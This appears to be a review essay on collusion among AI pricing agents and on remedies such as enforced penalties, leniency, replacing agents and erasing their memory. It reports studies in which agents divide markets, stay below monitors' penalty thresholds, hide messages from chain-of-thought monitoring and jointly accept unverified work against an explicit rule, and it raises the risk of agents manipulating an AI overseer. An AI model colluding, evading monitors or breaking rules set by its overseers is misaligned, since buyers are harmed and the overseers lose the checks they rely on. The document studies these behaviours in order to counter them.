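*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. Two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products, and chose how much of each to produce every round. Such agents tend to divide the market, with each firm specialising in one product. In some runs, the agents only read a text forbidding collusion. In others, a separate program checked for market division and applied a published series of penalties, which the researchers call a governance graph. The penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and then to temporary suspension. The agents read an update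 on their status before every decision.

Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. The drop with the written ban was too small and inconsistent to count as an improvement. With one model, GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result from the same model in a pricing game. Two GPT-5-mini agents that planned ahead set prices 57% above the competitive level, but 29% below it when their instructions told them to avoid collusion. The tasks may explain the difference, since a seller can obey by lowering its price, while a producer has to recognise that specialising in one product counts as collusion. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition only five times. They also note that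 firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that authorities may be unable to check whether firms have added it.

The low figure under enforcement is also hard to interpret, because the program that imposed the fines looked at market concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to decide how much collusion had taken place. The agents may have stopped colluding, or they may have learned to stay below the thresholds, much as Japanese builders changed their bids after learning which pattern had given them away. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves reduced profits, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the published threat alone rarely kept agents within the limits.

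Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried to end collusion that had already formed between pairs of language-model agents. The agents checked each other's programming work. They were allowed to accept it only after receiving the complete record of how it was done, but the channel between them was too small to carry it. Agents earned ten points for a correct verdict, and since the work was usually sound, pairs learned to accept it without the record.

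A ten-point penalty for each such acceptance had no significant effect with any of the three models tested. With GPT-6-Luna, both agents still accepted in 66% of rounds, compared with 83% without the penalty. With DeepSeek and Gemini, they accepted in almost every round. But the penalty only cancelled the reward for a correct verdict, so a larger penalty might have worked better. When an audit message also named the violation, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted fell to 19% with GPT-6-Luna, 82% with DeepSeek and 86% with Gemini.

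Fines and debarment also work only if their target lasts. A developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly and release it under a new name at almost no cost. Idowu and colleagues say there is no accepted standard for deciding when a modified agent becomes a new one. When an agent works for a company, an authority can avoid this problem by punishing the company, which has a lasting identity and money to lose. It may still be hard to decide how much blame the company deserves for conduct it neither programmed nor expected.

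### Confessions

A manager who agrees on prices with a competitor usually knows he has something to confess. A Q-learning program has only a table of prices and expected profits, with nothing in it to identify a choice as wrong. A language model can write a confession, but it can also misreport its own conduct or falsely accuse a competitor's agent. Someone would have to check its report against other records, and the confession adds little if those records are complete.

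Leniency also works only if agents put their own interests first. In the earlier example, the two firms under investigation can expect to pay a total of 60 if both stay silent and 100 if either confesses. A firm that cares only about its own fine does better by confessing, but two agents instructed to minimise their combined losses would stay silent. Agents working for the same owner may well have such instructions.

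Idowu and colleagues give one detailed example of leniency for algorithms, a two-stage price rule from the first version of Banerjee's *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023). The first seller to cut its price is guaranteed a top-up to its revenue only if its competitors then cut theirs to punish it. Like a minimum price in public tenders, the guarantee limits how much a price war can hurt the firm that cheated. If every seller understands this, prices fall immediately and nobody punishes anyone, so the top-up costs nothing.

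This argument is theoretical, and Idowu and colleagues report no experimental results for the rule. The rule requires sellers to anticipate a payment they may never receive. A language model could read about the guarantee, but a Q-learning program would learn of it only by cutting its price during training and collecting the money. If the top-up is too generous, agents could also take turns colluding and cutting prices to collect it.

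### Records and overseers

A platform can record every message, price and change to an agent's memory, so investigators may have much better evidence than they would against a human cartel. They still need to know how the agents would have behaved without colluding, since copies of one model may set the same price because they process the same information in the same way, without responding to each other.

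As with human sellers, high prices alone do not prove collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model of two firms that consider only immediate profit and choose their pricing algorithms independently. As they update the algorithms, both can end up charging as much as a cartel would. An investigator would need other evidence, such as inside information about the algorithms.

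Language models write out reasoning that an investigator can read, but *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring this text cannot detect collusion among pricing agents. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary sentences. Those that can infer what triggers a penalty may learn to avoid the trigger and keep colluding.

### The number and variety of sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested how market structure affects collusion using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. They ran each combination of sellers ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. Except where noted in the table, they instructed the agents to value future profits highly, with a discount factor of 0.95.

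| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical agents | 22% |
| Three identical agents | 36% |
| Four identical agents | 11% |
| Five identical agents | 3% |
| One agent that plans ahead and one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one of which cannot see the other's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the same model | 21% |

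Under the basic stability condition, even 20 firms with a discount factor of 0.95 could sustain a cartel. The five agents may therefore have failed more because they couldn't reach an understanding than because they were tempted to cheat. On average, two agents took 195 rounds to settle on a high price and four took 542, while five never did. But the basic condition is only a rough guide here, because the simulated products were not identical.

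Variety among AI agents disrupted collusion only when it made the sellers' aims, information or methods incompatible. When a large model faced a smaller one, the large model set the price and the small one followed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no clear difference between pairs of models from different companies and pairs of the same model. With GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience or access to data reduced prices but left them 36–42% above the competitive level. Regulators therefore cannot rely on competitors buying different AI models to keep prices low.

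Adding a seller also lowered prices in Garra's experiment, even though the newcomer picked random prices around the old competitive level. Prices fell below the competitive benchmark for the new market. Some of the drop came from ordinary competition for customers, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the newcomer disrupted collusion.

The May 2026 version of Banerjee's paper tests a different remedy from the two-stage rule. An intermediary collects promises from buyers to purchase at a reduced price and gives them as a block to the seller who offers the lowest price below a set threshold. The seller keeps those customers for a limited time, even if its competitor starts a price war. In 100 simulated runs of each version of the market, this order book reduced prices from 11.75% to 6.23% above the competitive level. It worked less well when the sellers had different costs, but still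 closed more than a third of the gap between prices and the competitive level. The algorithms had no information about the order book but learned that large price cuts had become more profitable.

The design of pricing tools can also encourage high prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants in an experiment used dashboards to build pricing algorithms. The researchers varied features common in commercial tools, including warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these features raised prices. Users chose higher starting prices and more cooperative strategies, so regulating the agents alone would not address the users' part in the problem.

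### Replacing one agent

Idowu and colleagues propose regularly replacing or retraining agents as a counterpart to staff rotation. Cahyono tested this by replacing one member of each colluding pair with an agent that had no memory of the earlier rounds.

When one agent was replaced but the reward for correct verdicts continued, collusion often returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it resumed within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it resumed in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. With DeepSeek, it always resumed, whether one agent or both were new. Choosing a replacement based on a different model did not prevent this. The remaining agent was already willing to accept unverified work, so collusion resumed as soon as the newcomer learned that acceptance was rewarded.

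When the reward stopped, newcomers followed the rule, but the remaining agents often continued to break it. Erasing both memories then stopped the rule-breaking completely. Human institutions have no equivalent, since an employer can transfer an official but cannot erase what she has learned.

Using one AI agent to supervise another may recreate the problem of overseers colluding with those they oversee. An overseer built on the same model as the agents it checks may share their blind spots, even if a different team operates it. Idowu and colleagues also warn that the supervised agents could manipulate the overseer.

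### Cooperation that designers want

Many AI agents are supposed to share information and divide work, so penalizing every sign of coordination could make them useless. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and think the solution depends on the task.

Identifying market division requires a benchmark, because some specialisation can save money when each of two firms makes one product more cheaply than the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore counted only specialisation beyond what competing firms would choose. They could calculate that level because they had written the rules of the market, but designers of a new system often cannot calculate it.

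The agents in Cahyono's experiment are harder to classify. They broke an explicit rule together, but nobody could have accepted work without breaking it, and most of the work they accepted was good. When the researcher enlarged the channel so that complete records fitted and then planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They seem to have been working around an impractical rule, with no commitment to protect each other's mistakes, but the people who wrote the rule had still lost the check they thought they had.

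### Incentives or direct access

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that institutions can control AI agents without anyone understanding how the agents work. Competition authorities treat companies in much the same way, by changing what those companies gain or lose from an action. Keppo and colleagues add that even the best available methods cannot fully explain a language model's decisions, and that high prices harm buyers whatever reasoning produced them. The effects of expected damages, enforced rules and additional sellers support this view, though all were observed in small simulated markets.

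The opposing argument is that fines and confessions make up for limited access to people's minds and records, which is less of a problem with software. Researchers can return an agent to an earlier point, change one thing and run it again, whereas an investigator can only guess how a human manager would have responded to a price cut that never happened. Fish and her co-authors added concern about a price war to agents' notes and found that the agents then charged more. Banerjee made one seller cut its price for five periods, and the other lowered its price too. When Banerjee then made the first seller raise its price, the other followed.

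The code can be hard to understand even for investigators who have access to it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) notes that reading source code requires costly work by experts, and proposes testing algorithms using the data they produce. Running an agent under controlled conditions avoids some of this work, but the results depend on which situations the investigator thinks to test.

Which mechanisms are needed depends on who controls the agents. A company whose agents are neglecting their checks can read the logs, repair the task or erase the agents' memories, and it has a strong reason to do so because it bears the loss. But when competing companies' agents keep prices high, the companies profit, so an authority still needs fines, market rules and the power to demand access. It should demand the agent's memory along with the model. In Cahyono's experiment, agents returned to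 following the rule once their memories were gone, so a company that handed over only the model could pass a test that its working agent would fail.
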